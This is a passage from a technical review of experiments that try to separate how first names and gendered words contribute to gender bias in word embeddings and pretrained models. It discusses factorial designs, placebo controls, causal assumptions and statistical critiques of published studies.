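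Clustering accuracy can be used for all four. An algorithm sorts stereotyped occupations into two groups using only their vectors, and the score is the share of occupations placed in the group matching their stereotype. With equal numbers of male and female stereotypes, a score near 0.50 means the groups have little to do with gender.

### Separate effects, joint effect and interaction

Let s(w, n) be the bias score, where w is 1 if the experimenter neutralised the gendered words and n is 1 if the experimenter masked the names. Both edits should lower the score, so it is convenient to count a reduction as positive, which reverses the sign used earlier:

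- Separate effect of the words = s(0,0) − s(1,0)
- Separate effect of the names = s(0,0) − s(0,1)
- Joint effect = s(0,0) − s(1,1)
- Interaction = joint effect − the sum of the two separate effects

The table shows three invented results. They start and end at the same scores but have different causes.

| | Redundant cues | Additive cues | Cues in a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
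| Words neutralised | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Names masked | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Both edits | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Interaction | 0.20 | 0 | −0.25 |

In the first column, neutralising the gendered words lowers the score by 0.02 and masking the names lowers it by 0.03. Making both edits lowers it by 0.25, which is 0.20 more than the sum of the separate effects, so the interaction is 0.20. Either cue can substitute for the other, so masking the names lowers the score only slightly while the gendered words remain (0.80 to 0.77) but much more once they are neutralised (0.78 to 0.55).

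In the second column, the separate effects of 0.12 and 0.13 add up to the joint effect of 0.25, so each edit lowers the score by the same amount with or without the other.

The third column shows the result when a bias needs both cues, as in the earlier four-sentence corpus, where "nurse" was close to "she" only because both appeared with "Mary". Breaking either link removes the whole association, so the second edit has no further effect.

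A common way to give each cue a single number is to average its effect over both orders of removal. In the redundant case, masking the names lowers the score by 0.03 if it comes first and by 0.23 if it comes second, for an average of 0.13. For the words, the average of 0.02 and 0.22 is 0.12. These averages, known as Shapley values, add up to the joint effect. But the additive case gives the same averages, even though someone cleaning a corpus could remove about half of the avoidable bias with either edit alone in that case and almost none in the redundant case. A study should therefore report all four scores.

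*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) measures how deleting one cue from a prompt affects Google's Gemma 4 model, once under a neutral header and once under a header that signals authority. The two effects differed so much that the study gives their average for reference only and does not test it.

Experiments on gender bias don't always fill all four cells. Yarrabelly and colleagues tested neutralised words and masked names separately, but they did not train an embedding on text with both edits. Their combined method masked names and added a new training objective that taught the model to label words as male, female or neutral. That result can't fill the missing cell because the gendered words were still in the text.

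### Why a single edit can miss a real cause

Redundancy is easiest to see when a model chooses between two answers. Suppose a model adds up its evidence and answers "she" if the total is above zero. Associations learned from pronouns contribute 2, associations learned from names contribute 2, and everything else contributes −1. The total is 3, so the answer is "she". Removing only the pronoun associations or only the name associations leaves a total of 1, so the answer is still "she". Removing both leaves −1, and the answer changes.

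Neither edit alone would change the answer, but each would lower the total by 2, with no interaction. An interaction can therefore come from what the experimenter measures, which is a reason to record probabilities as well as answers.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports this problem in image classifiers trained to tell cats from dogs. Alavi added eight artificial cues to the training images, such as a coloured border, that usually matched the correct label. Randomising one cue at a time in the trained models' inputs rarely changed the predictions, because the other cues outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions detected none of the eight cues in three of five training runs. A test that measured how far each edit moved the model's internal score detected all eight.

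Language models show a similar pattern when they learn facts. Nadkarni and colleagues took facts that OLMo 2 models had learned during a short stretch of training, such as the capital of France, and replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both the country and the city. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Accuracy fell to the baseline only when they replaced every document that mentioned either one. The models evidently had other sources for the facts, perhaps earlier training text or chains of documents. However, the larger edit replaced 17% to 44% of the documents, so some of the further drop could have come from the amount of text replaced.

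Removing one cue can also make a bias look worse. In another of Alavi's experiments, classifiers identified birds in photographs where both the background and a watermark were clues to the answer. Training on randomised backgrounds cut accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs with a misleading watermark, because the background no longer helped counteract the watermark. Randomising both cues raised accuracy in the worst group of photographs from 66.5% to 98.2%.

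Neutralising pronouns might worsen a name-based bias score even if it helps overall. A study should therefore test bias with names and with pronouns separately. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that removing known cues can make a model rely on unknown ones, which here would include proxies for gender.

### Controls

Masking names changes millions of tokens, which could alter an embedding regardless of what the tokens mean. A placebo edit controls for this by changing a similar amount of text without removing gender information. For name masking, the experimenter could mask surnames, which rarely indicate gender in English, although a famous one can identify a particular man or woman. For neutralising, the experimenter could merge frequent pairs such as "this" and "that" until the same number of tokens has changed. If masking surnames lowers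 the bias score by 0.02 and masking first names lowers it by 0.03, only 0.01 of the reduction can be attributed to gender.

The condition that edits both names and gendered words needs a placebo that makes both kinds of change. Otherwise, a large interaction might only mean that the vectors degrade once the damage passes some limit.

The placebo should use the same operation as the real edit. Alavi first compared edits with generic changes to an image's pixels, and 10 of 30 placebos, such as replacing one background with another of the same type, looked like real effects. When Alavi compared edits with such placebos instead, the false alarms fell to zero, though Alavi made this change after seeing the first results.

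Experiments that delete text can use a random deletion as the placebo. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) tests whether language models learn grammatical rules partly from sentences that don't directly illustrate them. Removing those sentences and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing a matched random group did, for all 15 grammatical phenomena and in all five models. Each retrained model had the same starting weights, data order and settings as its original.

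The four corpora should also have the same number of tokens, so a corpus that counterfactual data augmentation has doubled should not be compared with three of the original length. Deletions can also change which words a model is trained to associate. If a program deletes "Mary" near "nurse" without leaving a placeholder, a word2vec model with a window of five words on each side will pair "nurse" with a word that was previously too far away. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) keeps content words and total dataset size constant across its edited corpora. It also matches sentence lengths, except in the version that removes words such as "the" and "of".

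Each cell of the comparison needs more than one training run. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training text. They measured the correlation between each copy's gender bias across 60 occupations and US employment figures. It ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, even though none of the training text had been edited.

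Sellam and colleagues then trained every copy further on text with randomly swapped pronouns, and the average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261. This drop is small compared with the range between copies, so comparing one copy before the extra training with a different copy after it could easily have shown a rise. Comparing each copy with itself before and after the extra training made the effect clear (p = 0.001). Some noise remains even with identical starting conditions, since exact repeats of OLMo 2 training give slightly different models.

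Interactions need more runs than separate effects do. If the scores in each cell vary independently with standard deviation σ, and there are r runs per cell, the standard errors are

separate effect: σ√(2/r)
interaction: 2σ/√r

With σ = 0.03 and five runs per cell, these are about 0.019 and 0.027. The invented interaction of 0.20 would be clear, but the separate effects of 0.02 and 0.03 could easily be noise, so they don't show that names matter slightly more than words.

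The last control is a set of test items that the edit should not affect. In the study of facts, Nadkarni and colleagues also tested the models on facts they had not targeted, and accuracy on those barely changed. This suggests that the edit had not simply made the models worse. An equivalent check for gender would be whether "nurse" is still close to "hospital".

### Swapping, neutralising and masking answer different questions

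In the earlier corpus, "nurse" appears with "she" 90 times and with "he" 10 times. Swapping every pronoun tests whether the association reverses along with the counts. Merging both pronouns into "heshe" gives 100 uses of that word with "nurse" and tests whether the bias survives when pronouns no longer distinguish men from women. Masking names removes the gender information they carry and tests what bias remains.

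The choice of edit affects which scores make sense. If pronouns were the only source of the bias, swapping all of them would make nursing look like a male job. A signed score, positive for female and negative for male, would go from 0.4 to −0.4, for example, which is twice the change that neutralising the pronouns would produce. Clustering accuracy would stay the same, because the occupations would still form the same two groups. An experimenter who looked only at the clusters could therefore wrongly conclude that pronouns had no effect.

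Comparing the effect of swapping the gendered words with the effect of masking the names would also be unfair, because swapping reverses a cue and masking removes it. Neutralising the words and masking the names are not quite equivalent either. Merging "he" and "she" into "heshe" removes little besides gender, while replacing every name with one placeholder also removes hints of age and ethnicity and makes people harder to tell apart. Merging paired names, so that every Amy and every Frank becomes "amyfrank", would match "heshe" more closely.

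Removal and reversal can give opposite results when a model has already learned the association. The language model Olmo 3 is more likely to reason through a maths problem when its answer begins with "okay". To study this, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, took a partly trained version of the model and trained it on the next 10 billion tokens with every "okay" replaced by "chicken". The model almost stopped producing "okay" on its own, but when they supplied the word, it still reasoned and solved 38.3% of the problems.

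They then replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. After training on that text, the model responded to a supplied "okay" by writing another question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. Giving the word a new use had overwritten its old association, which removing the word had left in place.

If a pretrained model already associates Mary with nursing, masking names in later training may leave that association intact, so a small effect from masking would be weak evidence about where the association came from. Later training on text that puts Mary in contexts typical of men might change it. Testing where the association originally came from would mean masking names from the start of training.

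### What the comparison assumes

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies what would have happened under a different treatment. In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) explain three assumptions it usually needs. Ignorability means nothing influences both who gets the treatment and how they would respond to it. Positivity means every unit could have received either treatment. Consistency means that the treatment is one well-defined thing and that treating one unit does not affect another.

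In a training experiment, the researcher decides which corpus to edit, so the first two assumptions are easy to meet. Consistency is harder to meet, and Feder and colleagues point out that even random assignment does not guarantee it, because a treatment can have several versions with different effects. For example, "neutralising" could mean substituting "heshe", "they" or "person", and "masking" could mean using one placeholder or a numbered series. The result applies only to the version the experimenter used.

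Under the second half of consistency, each training run counts as one observation, because editing a document changes the whole model, including how it handles words from documents that nobody edited. Retraining one model on ten million edited sentences therefore gives a single observation of the edit.

The experiment also assumes that the edit changes only the intended cue. Feder and colleagues warn that an incomplete word list can create a new false cue. If a program neutralises every pronoun except "herself", that word becomes a rarer but still clear sign of a woman. Edits by language models can also introduce unintended changes. *VoirDire* (2026) notes that a rewrite can pass its checks and still change something else, and concludes that such errors need to be small relative to the intended change.

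*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) cancels some of these errors by rewriting each text twice. The study measured how qualities such as positive sentiment affect the scores a reward model gives to other models' answers. When GPT-4o rewrote a text to change its sentiment, it also tended to correct typos, so the rewrite differed from the original in two ways. Reber and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o change the sentiment back in a second rewrite, which they compared with the first. The typos were corrected in both rewrites, so that difference disappeared.

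An experimenter could treat a training corpus the same way and compare a version rewritten from female to male with one rewritten from female to male and back to female. This comparison works only if the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction and their effect on the score simply adds to that of the intended change. The first condition would fail if the editor tended to upgrade degrees when it turned women into men, as in the earlier case where Amy's Bachelor of Nursing became Frank's Master of Nursing.

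Editing test text requires the further assumption that a model trained on ordinary English isn't reacting to "heshe" or a placeholder simply because it is unfamiliar. *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs* (2026) raises the same concern about hiding a signer's face from a translation model trained with faces visible. The study therefore also trained models without the face. Accuracy differed on some kinds of sentence, but training without the face did not consistently improve it. Unfamiliar input was apparently not the main problem there, but the same may not hold for text.

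If all these assumptions hold, the four scores show the effect of these edits only for this corpus and training procedure. Another corpus might mention nurses mostly by surname, so first names would contribute little to the bias. There may also be other causes. In the invented example, the score is still 0.55 after both edits. If that is reliably above chance, the remaining bias must come from something else, such as proxies or gendered words missing from the list.

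## Do names or gendered words matter more in word embeddings?

Two experiments have come close to separating the effect of names from that of gendered words in static word embeddings, but neither shows which matters more. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues swapped gendered words, stereotyped words stayed in separate male and female clusters. Swapping first names as well partly broke up the clusters. Yarrabelly and colleagues merged gendered words in one version of a corpus and masked names in another. They concluded that names are the main source of the bias, but their results are too weak to support this.

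### Stereotyped words stay together after debiasing

Both experiments responded to the failure of methods that edit an embedding's vectors instead of its training text. Hard debiasing, introduced by Bolukbasi and colleagues, removes the part of each gender-neutral word's vector that lies along the gender direction, so that "nurse" is as close to "he" as to "she". GN-GloVe trains an embedding to concentrate gender in one coordinate of each vector, which the user can then drop.

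Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that both methods mostly hide the bias. Their clustering test has three steps:

1. In the original embedding, find the 500 words that lean furthest towards "he" and the 500 that lean furthest towards "she", leaving out words that are gendered by definition.
2. Take the debiased vectors for the same 1,000 words and sort them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar vectors and gets no information about gender.
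3. Calculate the share of words whose group matches their original lean.

Hard debiasing lowered this share only from 99.9% to 92.5%, and GN-GloVe scored 85.6%, compared with 100% for ordinary GloVe.

The arithmetic of similarity explains why the clusters survive. If w and v are vectors of length 1, g is the gender direction, and w⊥ and v⊥ are the parts of the vectors without it, then

w·v = (w·g)(v·g) + w⊥·v⊥

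Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.6 and each has a component of 0.3 along the gender direction g. That direction contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to the similarity, so removing it leaves 0.51, and the two words are still neighbours. The remaining similarity comes from everything else the words share in the training text, which could include female names.

Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on the debiased vectors of 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words, then had it predict whether each of the other 4,000 had originally leaned male or female. It was right for 88.9% of words after hard debiasing, compared with 98.3% before. With GN-GloVe, it was right for 96.5%.

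Neither test separates gender from topic. The male words in the hard-debiasing experiment included "rookie", "teammates" and "training camp", which would probably group together even in a corpus with no gender cues. The female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", whose link to women is not a stereotype. A perfect edit might therefore still score well above 50%, so the useful comparison is with the same embedding before the edit.

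More recent work on other embeddings supports the same conclusion. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) removed one or more gender directions from GloVe, word2vec and FastText vectors. Removing the first direction reduced direct bias almost to zero in all three. Scores on a second measure, the word embedding association test, fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as they removed more directions.

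### The word embedding association test

The word embedding association test (WEAT) measures whether one set of words is closer to male terms than another set is. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) describes it as an adaptation of the Implicit Association Test, which infers people's biases from their response times. WEAT uses the similarity between vectors instead.

A typical version compares eight maths words, such as "algebra", with eight arts words, such as "poetry". For each word w, it calculates

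s(w) = average cos(w, male terms) − average cos(w, female terms)

A positive value means that the word is closer to the male terms. The effect size is

d = (average s for maths words − average s for arts words) / standard deviation of s over all 16 words

If the maths words average 0.05, the arts words average −0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.05, then d is 1.6. With sets of equal size, d cannot exceed 2. There are 12,870 ways to divide the 16 words into two sets of eight. To test significance, WEAT counts how many of them give a difference at least as large as the original one.

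The male and female terms can be gendered words or first names, and the choice affects the result. Gonen and Goldberg ran three such tests with names after hard debiasing had removed the link to gendered words. Male names were still significantly closer to career, maths and science words, and female names to family and arts words.

WEAT has weaknesses as a measure of how much bias an edit removes. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. WEAT's effect size, d, is also a ratio, so an edit that shrank every association to a tenth of its original size would leave d unchanged.

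### Adding name swaps to word swaps

Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained word2vec embeddings on two large corpora, Wikipedia and the newswire collection Gigaword. They compared the unedited text with eight treatments, including several kinds of data edit and several versions of hard debiasing. The cleanest comparison for names is between two versions of counterfactual data augmentation, one that swaps only gendered words and one that also swaps paired first names. These are the WEAT effect sizes, with gendered words as the male and female terms:

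| Training text | Gigaword, maths–arts | Gigaword, science–arts | Wikipedia, maths–arts | Wikipedia, science–arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| Gendered words swapped | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| Gendered words and names swapped | −0.49 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 1.54 |

Adding the name swaps lowered the score in all four columns, though in the last one it only reversed an increase. The Wikipedia scores are still puzzling, because when a corpus includes its own swapped copy, "he" and "she" should appear beside each unedited word about equally often, and that word's gender associations should nearly vanish. Small remaining associations, perhaps from gendered words that the list missed, could still produce a large d because d is a ratio. These scores are therefore poor evidence of how much bias each edit removed.

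A third test used first names as its gendered terms and compared career words with family words. Swapping only the gendered words did not reduce the measured bias on this test. On Gigaword, d was 1.74 for the original text and 1.79 after the word swaps. It fell to 1.45 when counterfactual data substitution (CDS) swapped names too.

The main evidence about names comes from a clustering test. Hall Maudslay and colleagues took the 1,000 most biased words in each original embedding and reduced their new vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data. They then sorted the words into two groups with k-means and measured the groups' purity with the V-measure, which is 1 if the groups match gender perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to it.

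Swapping only gendered words left the clusters largely intact. With CDS and name swaps, the V-measure fell to 0.420 on Gigaword and 0.609 on Wikipedia, 58% and 39% below the original embeddings. Name swaps, whether combined with CDS or augmentation, produced significantly less pure clusters than every other treatment. The edit did little damage to the embeddings' general quality. The correlation between their similarity scores and human judgements fell only from 0.385 to 0.380 on Gigaword and from 0.368 to 0.362 on Wikipedia.

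A 58% cut in purity is a smaller change than it sounds. If the two groups are equal in size and errors are equally common in both, the V-measure is

V = 1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

and e is the share of words in the wrong group. A V-measure of 0.420 then corresponds to e ≈ 0.14, and 0.609 to e ≈ 0.08. About 86% of the words on Gigaword and 92% on Wikipedia would still be in the group that matched their original gender.

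The reclassification test also showed that the embeddings still held much gender information. After CDS with name swaps, a classifier recovered the original gender of 88.9% of biased words on Wikipedia. This rate was significantly lower than for any other treatment, but far above the 50% expected from guessing.

### What the name swaps show

Swapping names changes thousands of extra words, so the improvement might come from the longer list rather than from editing names in the text. To check, Hall Maudslay and colleagues ran a version of hard debiasing with the same 5,000 names. Purity fell by only 11% on Gigaword and 1% on Wikipedia. They took this as a sign that the longer list did not explain the improvement.

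The control is weaker than it looks because hard debiasing uses the names only in its second step, after it has removed the gender direction. This step adjusts the two words in each listed pair, such as Amy and Frank, until both are equally far from every neutral word. Adding names to the list moves the vectors for those names but not the vector for "nurse". So the control could hardly have changed how stereotyped words cluster with each other, whatever role names had played in training.

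A treatment can reduce direct bias much more than indirect bias. On Wikipedia, hard debiasing with names had the best WEAT scores of any treatment, at −0.46 for maths–arts and −0.42 for science–arts, but it barely changed the clusters.

The two studies may also have clustered different kinds of words. Gonen and Goldberg left out words with capital letters when they tested hard debiasing, which would exclude most names. Hall Maudslay and colleagues put all their text in lower case and do not mention removing names from the 1,000 most biased words, which probably include some. Dev and Phillips (2019) noticed in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* that many of the most gendered words in another Wikipedia embedding were names. Swapping Amy with Frank in half of the documents would make the vectors for those two names more alike and lower the purity score, even if "nurse" stayed as close to "hairdresser"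 as before. Repeating the test without names would show how much of the 58% comes from stereotyped words.

The significance tests also do not measure how much the results would vary between training runs. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) reviews evidence that embeddings vary with the random seed and that the choice of gendered word pairs can greatly change a bias score. Random seeds alone are unlikely to explain a 58% fall together with another large fall on a second corpus.

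The bigger gap is that Hall Maudslay and colleagues never swapped names alone. They found that swapping names helps once the gendered words have been swapped. They also found that balancing pronouns does not remove the clusters, so something else in the text can sustain them. Without a names-only condition, they cannot tell whether names carry most of the bias or either cue alone can sustain it.

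### Swapping only gendered words does not fix names

Dev and Phillips tested an edit that swapped gendered words but not names, and scored the two separately. In 4.57 billion tokens of Wikipedia, they swapped each occurrence of a gendered word with probability 0.5, using 75 word pairs, and then trained GloVe on the result.

Their score is the correlation between two rankings of a list of professions, one by closeness to the average vector for male terms and the other by closeness to the average for female terms. A score of 1 means that the professions come in the same order for both genders. The swaps raised the score from 0.798 to 0.983 when the terms were gendered words, but it fell from 0.832 to 0.714 when the terms were names.

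Taken at face value, the results show that the edit nearly removed the bias of "he" and "she" but increased the bias of names like John and Amy. The first finding is credible, but another of their results casts doubt on the second. They also swapped every gendered word, with probability 1. If each word has exactly one partner, this only exchanges labels, so "he" takes over the contexts of "she" and names keep the same relation to professions. The names score should then have stayed near 0.832, but it fell to 0.587. Accuracy on a standard set of analogies also fell, from 0.623 to 0.321, so the full swap evidently did some other damage. "Her", which has no single partner, may account for part of it.

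A safer reading is that swapping gendered words did not reduce the bias attached to names. This fits the career–family result on Gigaword, where the swaps also left a names-based score unchanged. It shows that names keep their associations when the pronouns around them change, but not how much those associations contribute to the clustering of "nurse" and "hairdresser".

Dev and Phillips also calculated a gender direction from ten common male and ten common female names. Its cosine similarity with the direction from gendered words was 0.809. Names and gendered words therefore seem to capture much the same difference, which gave Yarrabelly and colleagues the idea that names might cause stereotyped professions to cluster together.

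### Merging gendered words and masking names

Yarrabelly and colleagues trained word2vec on Fil9, a small extract of Wikipedia, and on versions of it with gendered words merged or names masked. They also tried their new training objective with and without masked names. This objective taught the model that "actor" is male and "nurse" is neutral.

They scored each embedding by clustering 91 professions, 46 with a male stereotype and 45 with a female one according to crowd workers. Each score is an average over 15 runs:

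| Embedding | Clustering accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.580 ± 0.028 |
| Gendered words merged | 0.597 ± 0.017 |
| Names masked | 0.584 ± 0.036 |
| New objective | 0.574 ± 0.011 |
| Names masked and new objective | 0.516 ± 0.005 |

Lower scores mean less bias, and neither data edit scored lower than the original. Yarrabelly and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that masking names did slightly better than merging gendered words, which "might suggest" that names are the stronger carrier. They later conclude that names, more than gendered words, are the silent carriers of gender bias.

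The gap between the two edits is 0.013, or about one profession out of 91. The paper does not define the ± figures. If they are standard deviations over 15 independent runs, the standard error of the gap is

√[(0.0169² + 0.0356²) / 15] ≈ 0.010

which gives t ≈ 1.3. A gap at least this large would appear about one time in five if the edits had the same effect. If the figures are standard errors, t is only about 0.3. It is also unclear whether each run trained a new embedding or only repeated the clustering. In the second case, the spread would not include the variation between training runs, and the evidence would be weaker still.

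Both edits scored slightly worse than the unedited text, so even a reliable gap between them would show only that masking names worsened the score less than the other edit did.

### There was little bias to remove

A score of 0.580 is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because guessing gives about 0.54, not 0.50. K-means produces two groups without labelling them male or female, so Yarrabelly and colleagues try both labellings and keep the better score. If the first labelling gets 41 of the 91 professions right, the second gets the other 50 right, and the score is 50/91.

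Suppose the groups have nothing to do with stereotypes and are about equal in size. The number of matches under one labelling averages 45.5, with a standard deviation of about √91/2 ≈ 4.8. Keeping the better labelling turns every shortfall into a surplus, so the score exceeds one half by the average distance from 45.5. For a roughly normal distribution, that distance is √(2/π), or 0.80, times the standard deviation:

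expected score ≈ (45.5 + 0.80 × 4.8) / 91 ≈ 0.54

If one group is much larger than the other, chance is closer to 0.50.

The original embedding therefore got about 53 professions right, compared with about 49 expected by chance. About one in seven random splits would do at least as well. Averaging over 15 runs does not remove this luck, because every run uses the same professions and nearly the same vectors. For example, if k-means happens to separate medical jobs from military ones in one run, it may do so in the others.

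This leaves very little room for an edit to show a benefit. By contrast, the original embeddings of Gonen and Goldberg and of Hall Maudslay and colleagues had almost perfectly separated clusters. The choice of words probably explains much of the difference, since both teams chose words that leaned strongly towards one gender in the embedding. Yarrabelly and colleagues used professions chosen by crowd workers, some of which may barely have leaned at all. Fil9 is also small, as they point out, and gives lower-quality vectors.

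### The best score combined masking with a different objective

The only large improvement came from masking names and changing the training objective together. The new objective alone scored 0.574, and adding the mask lowered the score to 0.516. That drop of 0.058 is large compared with the reported spread, and it is the study's strongest evidence that names matter.

It does not compare names with gendered words, though, because the gendered words were still in the masked text. The new objective may have suppressed what the model learned from gendered words, and the bias may have fallen only when the names were removed too. But the objective also changed the vectors of every other word, so the result might have another cause.

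The two clusters that the paper lists for the combined method also conflict with this score. The first has 27 professions with a male stereotype and 19 with a female one, and the second has 19 and 26. Labelling the first cluster male and the second female gets 27 + 26 = 53 of 91 professions right. That is 0.582, almost the same as the original embedding's score and far from 0.516. The list may come from a different run, but the reported spread of 0.005 is less than half a profession, so such a run would be very unusual. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the best score is weak evidence too.

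The methods rank differently on other measures. In an analogy test, the original embedding chose the stereotyped pair 17.5% of the time, the combined method 12.5%, and hard debiasing 8%. Yarrabelly and colleagues reasonably object that this test favours hard debiasing, because the test and the method both rely on the difference between "he" and "she".

### The neighbours of "nanny"

Yarrabelly and colleagues also looked at the words closest to "nanny". In the original embedding, these included "housewife", "aunt" and "governess". With the new objective, the four closest were Polly, Tillie, Lizzie and Gilda. They took this as evidence that female names were the source of the bias, since the names remained close after the gendered words had moved away.

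Masking names did help by one measure. The share of neighbours that were close to "nanny" largely because of gender fell from 0.65 to 0.38. But the new objective reduced the share to 0 with all the names still in the text, so masking was not needed on this measure.

The neighbours of "nanny" under the new objective also included Mulder, Apu and Morty, and those under the combined method included Frasier, Columbo and Stewie. These are male television characters, and *The Nanny* was an American sitcom. Another possible explanation is therefore that, in a small extract of Wikipedia, "nanny" is close to names largely because it appears in articles about television. Closeness to a name also doesn't show that the name caused the bias, because both words could have acquired their gender from the same pronouns.

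The lists also show that the mask missed many names, whether Yarrabelly and colleagues meant it to cover only common gendered names or all named entities. After masking, the neighbours of "nanny" still included Roseanne, Kudrow, Frasier and Columbo. Fil9 has no capital letters, which would make it hard for named-entity software to find names. An incomplete mask would make names look less important than they are, so the lack of improvement from masking is not good evidence against the importance of names either.

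### Research since 2024

No replication of either experiment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. In the closest recent study, *Name-Based Embedding Debiasing* (July 2026), Cafferata and Beiró edited vectors instead of text. They sampled a million differences between pairs of first-name vectors in a pretrained GloVe embedding, found the main directions in which the names differ, and removed those directions from every word's vector.

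Removing those directions lowered clustering accuracy for stereotyped words only from 0.989 to 0.945, which suggests that most of these words' bias lies elsewhere. Hard debiasing, which removes the direction defined by gendered words, lowered it further, to 0.914. A classifier could still recover gender with about 97% accuracy after either treatment.

This is evidence that removing what distinguishes names from each other is not enough to remove the bias, but it is only weak evidence about where the bias came from. During training, names could have made the vectors for "nurse" and "hairdresser" similar by giving the two words similar contexts, and the vectors could stay similar after someone removes the name directions. Gonen and Goldberg had already found that bias also remains after removing a direction based on gendered words.

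Nastas (2025), in *Reducing Gender Bias in a Dutch Language Model through Counterfactual Data Substitution*, continued training a Dutch version of BERT on children's stories edited using CDS with name swaps. The model was less biased than the original on 56 of 100 test sentences, which was not a significant improvement. A model trained on the unedited stories was less biased than the original on 62. Nastas suggests that the stories may already have had less stereotyped characters than most text, in which case swapping could have undone some of their benefit. Nastas did not test names and gendered words separately.

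### Are names and gendered words redundant?

The two main experiments fill different cells of the factorial design:

| Training text | Hall Maudslay and colleagues (V-measure, Gigaword) | Yarrabelly and colleagues (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | About 1.00 | 0.580 |
| Only gendered words edited | Clusters largely intact | 0.597 |
| Only names edited | Not tested | 0.584 |
| Both edited | 0.420 | Not tested |

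If the table is treated as one experiment, editing either names or gendered words alone does little, and editing both does much more. Redundant cues would produce this pattern. Such redundancy is plausible because "Mary" and "she" appear in many of the same passages, and each could link "nurse" to "hairdresser". It would also explain why Yarrabelly and colleagues found no benefit from masking names, even if names matter.

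But the studies are too different to combine in this way. The only names-only result comes from an embedding whose professions barely clustered by gender before the edit, and from a mask that missed many names. In that embedding, an edit that removed half of the bias might have looked no better than one that removed none. Given the results in the table, names could still account for most of the bias, and swapping names alone on Gigaword could have worked as well as swapping both names and gendered words.

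The edits also differ. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replaced each name with one of similar frequency, while Yarrabelly and colleagues replaced thousands of names with one very common token and merged "he" and "she" into another. Frequency alone can affect bias scores. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) reports that in randomly shuffled copies of Wikipedia, where co-occurrence is meaningless, more frequent words still scored as more male on an embedding-based measure. Masking names also removes information besides gender, since *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) found that names cluster by religion and other social categories as well.

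Finally, the scores come from different words and different calculations. One measures the cluster purity of 1,000 strongly gendered words, possibly including names, after t-SNE has flattened their vectors. The other counts matches among 91 professions. Redundancy is therefore a hypothesis, but the first experiment could test it directly by adding the missing condition, swapping only names on Gigaword. The V-measure should stay near 1 if either cue can sustain the clusters, and fall to about 0.42 if the clusters depend mainly on names.

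## Does editing gendered words also change what a pretrained model associates with names?

The best evidence so far suggests that editing gendered words only slightly changes what a pretrained model associates with names. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on text with its gendered words swapped. The new model hardly distinguished male from female nouns, but it distinguished male from female names almost as much as the original BERT did. Later studies have mostly tested models on the same kind of word they edited, so they cannot show whether the effect spreads to names.

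There is reason to expect names to keep their associations. Suppose a corpus contains "Mary said she was tired" and "Mary studied nursing". Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds "Mary said he was tired", so "Mary" now predicts "he" as well as "she". But the second sentence has no gendered word to swap, so its copy is identical, and "Mary" predicts "nursing" as strongly as before. Swapping can therefore weaken only the associations that "Mary" acquired through gendered words.

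### Counting gendered completions

The measure that Webster and colleagues designed, DisCo (for "discovery of correlations"), uses 14 templates such as "PERSON studied BLANK at college". It has four steps:

1. Fill the PERSON slot with each entry from a list of male and female words. One version of the test uses first names that belong to one gender more than 80% of the time in US Social Security records. The other uses gendered nouns, such as "the poetess".
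2. Record the model's three likeliest words for the BLANK slot.
3. Use a chi-squared test to check whether each of these words came up significantly more often for one gender. The threshold is stricter than usual because there are so many tests.
4. Count the words that pass, and average the count over the templates.

A score of 3.4 means the average template had 3.4 completions tied to one gender. Art and music were consistently gendered as subjects of study, and "cook" and "read" as activities. When Webster and colleagues grouped the names and nouns randomly instead of by gender, every score was 0.0 or 0.1, so chance differences between groups cannot explain the higher scores.

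DisCo doesn't require choosing the stereotypes in advance, and it uses the same templates for names and nouns. But it counts differences without measuring their size, so an edit that halved every difference could leave the score unchanged.

The score also depends on the length of the list. Suppose a model predicts "nursing" for 10% of female names and 5% of male names. With 1,000 names of each gender, the chi-squared statistic is 18.0, which is significant even after correcting for several hundred tests, but with 100 of each it is 1.8, which is not significant even without a correction. The list of names is probably much longer than the list of nouns, so the higher score for names in the original BERT (3.4, against 1.0 for nouns) doesn't show that the model stereotypes names more strongly than nouns. Comparing scores for the same list before and after an edit is safer because the length doesn't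 change.

### Swapping gendered words

Webster and colleagues applied CDA to English Wikipedia, using the word pairs that Zhao and colleagues compiled. They then trained BERT Large and ALBERT Large from scratch on the original and swapped sentences together. ALBERT Large is a much smaller relative of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer.

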